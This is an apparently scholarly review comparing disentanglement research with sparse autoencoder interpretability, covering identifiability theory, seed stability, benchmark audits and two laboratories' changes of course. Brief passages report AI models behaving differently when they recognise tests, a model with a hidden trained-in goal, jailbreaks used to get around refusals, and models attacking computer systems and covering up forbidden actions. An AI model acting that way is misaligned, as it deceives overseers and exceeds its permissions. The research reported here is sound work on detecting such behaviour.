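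On the medium version of CLEVRTex, a rendered dataset with textured objects, a small question-answering network scored 58.8% with ordinary features from DINOv2, a pretrained network. It scored 71.1% with slots built from the same features. The slots also saved computation by reducing each image from 256 vectors to seven. Reducing the features to seven vectors with a simple clustering method gave only 49.7%, so the gain did not come from compression alone.

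The advantage was much smaller in the other comparisons. With a larger network, the medium version's figures were 70.3% and 73.3%, and ordinary features did better in the easy version. On the other two datasets, slots built from DINOv2 features changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +1.6 percentage points. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots help when data, variety or computation is limited.

This answers part of the criticism, because it measures a promised benefit and controls for the size of the representation. It does not answer the challenge from segmentation, because the comparison was with ordinary features, not objects segmented by SAM or HQES. All the scenes were also computer-rendered. Even a network given the true properties of every object did much worse on new combinations when it had trained on few combinations. Montero and colleagues had found the same limit with perfectly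 disentangled inputs.

### Which problems the moves solved

The three moves solved different problems.

| Move | Problem it solved | Problems that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision | Factors became identifiable, and users could choose models without labels | Experiments still used simple images and pairs made from known factors |
| Causal representation learning | Theory no longer required independent factors | Methods were fragile, and tests relied on synthetic data and the true factors |
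| Object-centric learning | Models could represent several objects and work on photographs | Object outlines often stood in for usefulness, and properties could still mix within a slot |

The improvement from weak supervision has the strongest support, from both a theorem that explains why it should work and the results of thousands of training runs. Causal representation learning has made more progress in theory than in practice, and experiments on the light tunnel show that its guarantees do not yet carry over reliably to even a simple real system. Object-centric learning has made the most progress on realistic images, but much of that progress depends on pretrained features, and segmentation models now do better on its most common benchmark task.

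Where researchers solved the old problems, they mostly did so by giving the learner more information, in the form of paired examples, interventions or features from a pretrained network. The problems that persisted were mainly in evaluation, because changing the learning problem did not by itself produce realistic tests or evidence of benefits. None of the new approaches helps much with the original task of finding unknown factors in a single collection of unlabelled images.

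## Running the same checks on sparse autoencoders

People who train sparse autoencoders have taken up the task abandoned in those moves. They look for unknown variables in a single unlabelled dataset, but it contains a language model's activations instead of pictures.

### Whether the comparison is fair

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that interpretability researchers had renamed an old problem. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and they call it superposition when a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Casper thought that much of this work added little to research on entanglement, which Bengio and colleagues had discussed in their 2012 review. Casper complained that influential articles from 2017 and 2020 on polysemantic neurons barely engaged with the disentanglement literature, but acknowledged that a 2022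 paper covered it much more thoroughly. Casper also suspected that the new vocabulary had isolated the two groups of researchers from each other.

Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One saw the same pattern in how safety researchers treat causality. Another thought words such as "reinventing" and "renaming" were far too strong, though mainly when applied to a different comparison in the essay. A third replied that reframing an old problem can itself be valuable.

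*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, one explanation for it. In superposition, a network gives many sparse features nearly perpendicular directions. A neuron can also be polysemantic when the features have exactly perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotated code from the 2019 theorem. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds that polysemantic neurons can arise by accident even when a network has enough neurons for every feature.

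Casper was right that polysemanticity is close to entanglement, but superposition adds a problem that VAE researchers rarely faced. A β-VAE might have ten latent variables for five factors, whereas an SAE must use sparsity to find more directions than the activations have dimensions.

SAEs also describe an already trained network. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that disentanglement research tried to learn a representation from scratch, while interpretability looks for a simpler account of an existing network. A researcher can change one entry of an SAE's code, put the result back into the language model and see how the model's behavior changes. Changing one coordinate of a VAE's code shows only how the output of the VAE's own decoder changes. The same questions are therefore fair to ask of SAEs, but the answers from disentanglement research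 may not apply.

### What sparsity adds to the theory

Suppose activations have two dimensions and contain two features, only one of which is active at a time. One unit of the first feature has the code (1, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns this code into (0.71, −0.71). Both codes allow perfect reconstruction, but the rotated one has two active entries instead of one. A common SAE loss penalises the sum of the entries' absolute values, which rises from 1 to 1.41. If the real features are sparse, a sparsity penalty can therefore distinguish them from their mixtures, which the penalties in β-VAE and its relatives could not do for position and size.

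An SAE's decoder is also linear, which excludes the nonlinear mixtures that the 2019 theorem allows. This brings the problem closer to linear independent component analysis, which is solvable.

The same penalty can favour the wrong answer. If the two features are usually active together at equal strength, their code is (1, 1), and the rotation turns it into (1.41, 0), so the mixture is now the sparser description. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure called feature absorption. Text about a pig should activate both a "pig" entry and a "mammal" entry, but an SAE can activate one entry instead of two by adding the mammal direction to "pig" and switching "mammal" off for pigs. In the same way, an entry for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

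A large dictionary creates another ambiguity. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1, d₁ and d₂, and add a third, d₃, halfway between them. The activation d₁ + d₂ is also equal to 1.41 × d₃, so it has two possible codes. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, use a condition from compressed sensing that rules this out. Let the matrix A project a code z, with at most k active entries, into a space with fewer dimensions. If another such code z′ gives the same result, then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k active entries. Sparse codes therefore stay distinguishable after projection if

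Av ≠ 0 for every nonzero v with at most 2k active entries.

This is the spark condition, which requires the spark of A, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, to be greater than 2k. In the example, any two of the three directions are independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active entry are unique because 3 is greater than 2. Codes with two active entries are not unique, because that would require a spark above 4.

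Zhou and Klindt apply the condition to networks that learn to predict labels. They assume the labels depend on the hidden variables only through n′ independent measurements, where n′ can be much smaller than the number of variables. If the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions, the best encoder is linear in the hidden variables, apart from any spare dimensions that do not affect the prediction. The learned measurements then satisfy the spark condition whenever the true ones do, so each observed representation has only one sufficiently sparse explanation. With fewer than n′ dimensions, the best encoder generally distorts the variables nonlinearly, and they cannot be recovered this way. In a simulation with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both fitted almost perfectly with eight or more.

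Nobody can check the spark condition for a language model's features, because those features are unknown. The condition is easy to satisfy in principle, since 768 dimensions are more than enough for 40 active entries. But directions can be nearly linearly dependent without being exactly dependent, and real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly. Even if a unique sparse explanation exists, SAE training may not find it.

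In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask whether two training runs give the same result, up to the order and sign of the entries. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features. Locatello led the 2019 study, and the new paper compares the instability of SAEs with the earlier problem. Its impossibility theorem shows that some dictionaries do not determine the codes. For any encoder using such a dictionary, another encoder reconstructs equally accurately but sometimes activates different entries, as when one uses d₁ + d₂ and the other uses d₃. Two runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries and still assign different codes to the same activation.

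A second theorem gives conditions under which the dictionary and the codes are both nearly identifiable. The main one is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D is the dictionary. It must hold for any z whose active entries come from the combined active entries of two codes seen in the data. In other words, directions that occur in the data must be nearly perpendicular. For two directions of length 1, δ is the absolute value of their cosine similarity. For d₁, d₂ and d₃ together, δ is 1, because one combination of them cancels out completely. The theorem also requires a low reconstruction error and varied codes, in which no two entries always occur together. Ada-GVAE's theory had a similar requirement.

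The condition can be estimated from a trained SAE, which is an advance on the untestable assumptions behind most VAE methods. Nelson and colleagues used it to design new SAEs. They allowed negative entries, then penalized overlapping directions, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table shows how closely the active entries agreed between runs, with a score of 1 meaning that both runs activated the same entries.

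| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| With negative entries | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

Each code has 40 active entries, so two runs agree on about 23 of them at a score of 0.398 and about 31 at 0.631. The complete design almost solved the synthetic problem, but on real activations it had the lowest agreement of the four designs, despite also having the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. The causal methods tested in the light tunnel also succeeded on data built to fit the theory, and their success did not carry over either.

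### How much two seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already measured the disagreement between dictionaries. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

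This is far more agreement than chance would produce, because random directions in a space this large are almost always nearly perpendicular. But it is too little to justify treating one dictionary as a complete list of the model's concepts. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so a plausible description doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear.

Much of the disagreement may concern less important features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the runs or almost none. These SAEs were only an eighth the size of the one for Llama, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries share more features across runs.

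Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable features by removing them from the code. They removed four unstable features for each stable one, because unstable features were active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Stable features more often tracked phrases and broader meanings.

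Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. But each run divided that region along different directions. This is the same rotation problem as before, but it affects only part of the code.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and used those that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed its inputs nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. UDR had similarly used agreement between runs to rank whole VAEs, and agreement has the same weakness here, because runs can share an error. Every run might absorb "mammal" into "pig", and the resulting feature would look stable.

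### Whether the benchmarks measure the goal

SAE researchers work with real language models, so they avoid the objection that their data are only simple shapes such as hearts and squares. But they don't know the true features of those models, and most have judged new designs by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this is only a proxy. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active entry could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each, but its code would explain nothing.

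SAEBench compares more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives, but in the usual range of sparsity they did best on five of the eight metrics, including those for absorption and for separating concepts. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to describe, but for most designs they made absorption worse. A researcher who optimised only reconstruction, the usual proxy, could therefore have chosen a worse SAE for many purposes.

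Some of the practical scores turned out to be unreliable too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's evaluations, although Chanin had also co-written SAEBench. Two of them fared especially badly:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It deletes the SAE entries linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
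- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the entries linked to one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others.

When Chanin deleted 500 entries, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin also ran the tests on synthetic data with known features and included a perfect SAE built from those features. Even with only ten entries deleted, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Chanin advises against using either score. Matryoshka SAEs had done better than other designs on both, so the case for them is weaker than it first looked, although they also did well on other metrics.

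Like disentanglement metrics, the remaining scores could separate very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for very different SAEs and only 0.08 for similar ones.

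*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. It compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values.

| Test | Trained SAEs | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

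Given these results, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses. The results do not show that trained SAEs find nothing, since the random versions still learned something.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether features that look separate also behave separately. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and applied several kinds of SAE to the activations of two language models. They scored the codes with metrics from disentanglement research, including DCI. Most features tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier usually needed about ten features to reach its best performance.

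They then steered the models by raising the feature most closely correlated with each concept, such as positive sentiment. Their selectivity score was

|Δ target| / Σ |Δ other|,

where Δ is the change in the log-odds of a concept and the sum covers the values of all unrelated concepts. A score of 0.25 means that the unrelated changes add up to four times the intended one. The averages for different SAEs and models ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so even in the best case the side effects outweighed the intended effect. A few individual features were much more selective.

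When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the features did not interfere with one another. But each feature still influenced several concepts. The experiment steered features at five times their highest normal activation, and weaker interventions might have caused fewer side effects. Still, the features passed the old disentanglement metrics but failed the steering test, which is more relevant and requires a trained model to intervene on.

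### Whether SAEs help on known concepts

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a practical safety problem, detecting prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. This reasoning resembles Bertrand's argument for combining disentangled codes with sparse predictors.

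They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals, and the jailbreaks in the test set were absent from training. The researchers also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model to put a dangerous-looking text into capital letters. The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations.

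The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues note another possibility, that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe combines many other concepts.

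Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested 113 classification datasets rather than one task. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. They asked whether adding SAE classifiers would help someone who already had five ordinary kinds of classifier. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. This avoids the mistake, familiar from disentanglement research, of choosing the best run using labels a real user wouldn't have.

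With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected SAEs to help most when data were poor, so they also tested with as few as two training examples, with one class as rare as 5%, or with up to half of the labels flipped. SAEs brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. Because noisy labels would make validation data misleading, the researchers tested that condition by comparing one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. They made the same comparison on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language, and the SAE classifier often did worse.

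The researchers had wanted SAEs to succeed, but *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising early gains repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline. Similarly, much of the apparent benefit of disentanglement vanished when Nai and colleagues compared equally informative codes.

The evidence on steering is less one-sided. *AxBench* (2025) tested methods for making a language model work a chosen concept into its answers, and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. According to Chanin, these baselines included simply asking for the concept in the prompt and difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that much of the problem lay in the labels used to choose SAE features. With a new labelling method, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA, an *AxBench*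 baseline that trains a small set of extra weights.

This is a substantial correction, because the dictionaries already contained useful directions that the earlier labels had failed to identify. Mueller and colleagues mention one possible reason: the features that respond to a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output. Selection had also been the main practical problem in disentanglement research, though researchers there had to choose between whole models. But matching LoRA does not make SAEs better than a simple prompt, and the result provides little evidence about side effects on other concepts.

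There is also little evidence so far that more stable features are more useful. Nelson and colleagues ran four of their SAEs for Pythia through SAEBench. The accuracy of classifiers built from a few features stayed between 0.906 and 0.909, although agreement between runs varied widely. Chanin's audit suggests that differences this small could be noise. The standard SAE also did best on spurious correlation removal, but that is one of the scores Chanin advises against.

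### Finding concepts nobody had listed

In all these comparisons, the researchers could name the concepts in advance. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers should use supervised methods in such cases. An SAE has a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of its target concept.

Smith and colleagues found such a case in their own experiment. The SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts included some that tracked formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so a classifier could have used these formatting differences to separate them without detecting harmful intent. They removed the differences before their main comparison. This made the final test slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have relied on the same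 differences.

Kantamneni and colleagues list three earlier successes for SAEs. SAEs helped researchers find and remove bias in a classifier, and identify unwanted features in a preference model, which scores a language model's answers during training. When labelled data were scarce, suppressing SAE features also worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). But each of these studies examined a single example, and their baselines varied in quality. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods could detect faulty datasets about as well as SAEs. Smith and colleagues agree that simpler methods might have found their formatting problem, given more time.

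There is reasonable evidence that SAEs can suggest hypotheses people would not have thought to test, but much weaker evidence that other methods could not have suggested the same ones. Given the seed results, a concept missing from one dictionary might still appear in another run, so its absence is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. A feature that is found still needs a separate test, such as an intervention, before anyone relies on its description.

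The table compares the two programmes on the four checks.

| Check | Disentanglement research | Sparse autoencoders | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Unlabelled samples cannot identify independent factors without further assumptions | Sparsity can make codes unique, but real models may not meet the conditions | Partly: both need assumptions, but SAE researchers can test some of theirs |
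| Methods | The seed mattered about as much as the choice of method | Two large SAEs shared 30% of their features, though stable features carried most of the signal in GPT-2 | Mostly: seeds matter in both, but less for the most important SAE features |
| Benchmarks | Simple images with known factors, and metrics that disagreed | Real language models, but proxies that can mislead and metrics that cannot rank similar SAEs | Yes for the metrics, no for the data |
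| Benefits | Little gain after adjusting for how much information a code contained | Rarely better than strong baselines on known concepts, with some success at finding unexpected ones | Yes for known concepts, but SAEs have better evidence of discovery |

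## Deciding whether to persist, narrow the aim or leave

Sparse autoencoders share several weaknesses with the methods that disentanglement researchers left behind, but this does not settle whether to stop working on them. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a general test of research programmes. In his account, a programme has a hard core of assumptions, which its members protect, and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they revise when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions mostly explain failures after the event.

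Disentanglement research gets a mixed result on this test. Rolínek and colleagues' explanation of VAEs implied that correlated noise would harm disentanglement, and Zietlow and colleagues' extension implied that slight changes to the images would do the same. Both predictions were correct. Predictions that disentanglement would improve learning and generalisation did much worse, since the gains mostly shrank or vanished under closer testing. The programme therefore made progress as a study of VAEs but struggled as a way to build useful representations.

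Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test sets no deadline. Degenerating programmes sometimes recover. In 1815 William Prout suggested that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute this until the discovery of isotopes a century later showed that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of them. If it is reasonable to wait ten years for a recovery, it is hard to say why waiting eleven would be unreasonable. Lakatos accepted that a person may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, provided they admit its poor record. Feyerabend replied that a standard that permits both staying and leaving gives no guidance.

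Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, which depends on its whole record of solving problems. Pursuing a theory means working on it, which can be reasonable if it has been improving quickly, even when a rival has the better record. For SAEs, acceptance would mean relying on a dictionary's feature descriptions when judging whether a model is safe. The evidence does not support that, but it leaves room for further research. Laboratories have mostly been deciding how many people should do that research, which is a separate question.

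The evidence from both programmes suggests five working rules, and each has a serious counterargument.

### Test the promised benefit before refining the proxy

Disentanglement researchers had several methods and metrics before anyone ran large tests of the benefits. A team at Google DeepMind later recognised the same mistake in its own work on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team writes that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It now thinks it made significant tactical errors. The team had hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, but felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that helped popularise SAEs, it learned little about whether they would.

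Nobody could say what a lower reconstruction error implied about what SAEs could do. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and there was no way to tell how much error was acceptable.

Google DeepMind's replacement for proxy metrics such as reconstruction error is the "proxy task". This is a concrete task on current models, such as finding a goal that someone has trained into a model, and success at it should be evidence of progress on the same problem in future models. Despite the similar name, a proxy task is much closer to a downstream task than to a proxy metric.

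An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, makes the best case against this rule. Baseline tests put interpretability methods at a disadvantage, because these methods aim at understanding while their competitors only have to produce the right output. The work that survives is then "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". This is a real danger, but a test can be designed so that understanding helps. For example, researchers using SAEs found features that seemed to track whether a language model could recall facts about a person or thing. They predicted that changing these features would change whether the model answered, and it did. The model invented answers to questions it would have declined, or declined easy ones. The rule is less useful for a theory whose benefits are too distant to test now.

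### Report the spread between seeds

With only a few seeds per method, the better of two disentanglement methods could easily score lower, and SAEs trained on the same data can share less than a third of their features. Comparing one run of each method is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

Training a large dictionary even once takes a lot of compute, so repeating the training may be impractical. Researchers can compare smaller dictionaries instead, but this may understate the disagreement, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more across training runs.

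A better objection to requiring several seeds is that some discoveries need only one run. If an SAE provides evidence that a model tracks which people it has information about, and an intervention confirms it, the finding stands even if a dictionary trained with another seed lacks that feature. The requirement matters most for claims that one method beats another or that a dictionary is a complete list of a model's concepts. For a single discovery, confirmation by a different method is more useful than a run with another seed.

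### Keep one test on real data with known answers

Causal methods that had worked on their inventors' synthetic data mostly failed in the light tunnel, a physical test device in which the experimenters controlled the true causes. Nobody can list the true features of a language model, but researchers can train a particular behaviour into one and ask other people to find it. Google DeepMind describes a study by Marks and colleagues in which investigators had to find a model's goal without being told what it was.

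Tests with known answers have to be constructed, so they may not resemble the cases that matter. In the study by Marks and colleagues, the investigators' dataset included a few obviously suspicious training documents, and some solutions were essentially elaborate searches for them. Google DeepMind doubts that such a search would work on a real hidden goal, though it still considers the study valuable. People can also overfit to a test. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

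Changing the test regularly helps reduce overfitting. The 2019 disentanglement competition kept its final photographs hidden and used unfamiliar objects in its second stage. For SAEs, someone outside the team developing the method could choose a new behaviour to implant for each round of evaluation.

### Write down what result would change the plan

Locatello and colleagues fixed their penalty strengths in advance, so nobody could suspect them of adjusting the grid to get a null result. Committing in advance also helps when deciding whether to continue a research programme, because after a failure there is nearly always some reason to carry on. When SAE classifiers did badly on unfamiliar prompts, Smith and colleagues also became less confident in the argument that had led them to expect better. They had good reasons for revising it, but a team that wanted to protect its method could have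 made the same revision and continued. Writing down a prediction before the test makes it harder to dismiss a failure as irrelevant.

Much good research does not start with a prediction. Google DeepMind describes a team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that follows its curiosity and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. One of the team's most useful projects began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards thinking it was in real use. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post went further and argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories.

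Google DeepMind's compromise is to limit the time spent exploring instead of the topic. Its researchers aim to explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a task that would validate what they have found. If they find none, they may set only one more time limit. The length is arbitrary, and Google DeepMind accepts that slower research needs longer. But it gives a team a deadline, which Lakatos's test lacked, and the team can stop then without implying that the idea was wrong.

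### After a pivot, rerun the test that the old programme failed

Ada-GVAE, a weakly supervised method, fixed an important failing of the unsupervised methods by giving users a way to choose a good model without labels. Object-centric researchers, by contrast, spent years measuring how well their models outlined objects before there was much evidence on how well those models generalised. Generalisation was one of the benefits that disentanglement had failed to deliver reliably.

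Interpretability now has a similar case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's list of active features with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. Subhash Kantamneni had previously led the study of SAE classifiers on 113 datasets.

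The new method also optimises reconstruction, which raises the question of whether a better score means a better explanation. In separate evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Agents with the new tool also outperformed the baselines on a benchmark in which automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the descriptions can include thoughts the other model never had, and that nobody can trace a description back to a particular part of the activation. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, which reduces the risk of invented thoughts in those cases but not in every description a user might read.

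An auditing benchmark is also a different test from the one that SAEs failed. That may be reasonable, because a new programme can have new aims, and a tool for suggesting hypotheses need not beat a linear probe at classification. The rule should cover only promises that were also made for SAEs. If someone proposes these descriptions as a way to detect harmful requests, the descriptions should be tested on the same unfamiliar prompts and against the same linear probe as SAEs were.

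### How two laboratories changed course

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give basic SAE research a lower priority. They had tested SAEs on a task chosen so that failure would be informative. The task had to be measurable and of interest to people outside interpretability. Among such tasks, they looked for one where SAEs might have an advantage. They also reasoned that if SAEs would be useful for ambitious goals later, they should already make something new possible.

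The team considered its own negative result insufficient and also cited other groups' failures with probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The shortage of clear successes worried the team more than any single failure, because a major advance should beat simple methods more easily. The team still narrowed its use of SAEs instead of abandoning them. It kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour and recommended that researchers in future work pick a known fault, find its cause and verify the repair.

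The weakest part of the decision was its conditions for resuming the work. The team would reconsider if it found an important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on the core problems, but it named no result that would meet either condition. One of the failures it cited was the steering result in *AxBench*, and *Steering LLMs?* has since traced much of that failure to poor feature labels. The March statement gives no way to tell whether this finding is enough for the team to reconsider.

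In December 2025 the team changed its aim from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving safety problems with the simplest method that works. Its main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time on existing tests but had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, then subtracted it. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of work.

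Google DeepMind says such experiments could be flawed because the subtracted direction might itself affect misbehaviour, but it doubts that this happened here. It also says its new approach rests on lessons from many projects, so the argument does not depend on this example. But those lessons come largely from the team's own experience, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think. Lindsey's reasons include a greater need for interpretability. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions,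 and investigators need to know why. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes.

These are good reasons to want tools that read activations, but they are not evidence that any particular tool works. An outsider also should not treat the two laboratories as independent sources, because Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's statement and Lindsey's team supplied the statement's main example. Neither laboratory's decision ended SAE research. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new type of SAE from the company's fellows programme.

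### The case for persisting

People who argue for persistence are often defending different things. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends interpretability as a whole. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote *AxBench*, so he is not defending SAEs in particular. He has watched several unfashionable topics, including neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning, become central to AI, and concludes that judging individual claims is wiser than dismissing whole fields.

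Potts concedes that interpretability had no clear success in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had analysed the model's internals to find or fix the problem. The work on Sonnet 4.5 soon provided a possible success, though it used a far simpler tool than an SAE.

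*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team in a personal capacity, defends the aim of full understanding, which Google DeepMind had given up four days earlier. It compares full understanding to using a debugger on a program, and pragmatic methods to printing a few values and guessing. An engineer who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will fail.

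The essay offers evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Newer work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that this comparison is not quite fair, because the newer work trains special models that are easier to interpret, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests so far. Lakatos asked for this kind of candour from people who stay with a struggling programme. A reply to the essay questioned the goal itself, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind and that a more modest goal would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

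In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire wants to keep the field's ambitious aim but stop using sparse dictionaries. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, the main reason for using SAEs. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If the same is true of language models, researchers could study the neurons directly, and SAEs would be a solution to the wrong problem. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it during talks with Goodfire. His interest may bring the research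 money, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true.

Neural networks are the best-known example of persistence succeeding. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks with one layer of adjustable weights could not compute some elementary functions. As with the 2019 theorem, readers often thought a limit on one class of methods applied to the whole idea. Interest revived in the 1980s, when researchers showed how to train networks with more layers, then faded again until a large network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

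The example supports persistence only when an approach is producing results. In the 1990s, banks used neural networks to read handwritten cheques, so the approach was passing a real test with known answers while it was out of fashion. Under a strict rule of leaving when baselines do better, many researchers would still have left in the 2000s, when other methods often beat neural networks on the small datasets of the time. Nobody then could have specified how much more data and computing power neural networks would need to do better.

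People remember neural networks because they succeeded, and lists of vindicated fields leave out the ideas that stayed unfashionable because they did not work. Choosing disentanglement as the comparison introduces the opposite bias, because it is instructive for its disappointments. It is also a single case that only partly resembles SAE research, so it cannot show how often struggling programmes recover. Estimating that rate would require collecting many programmes at a similar stage, without knowing how they ended.

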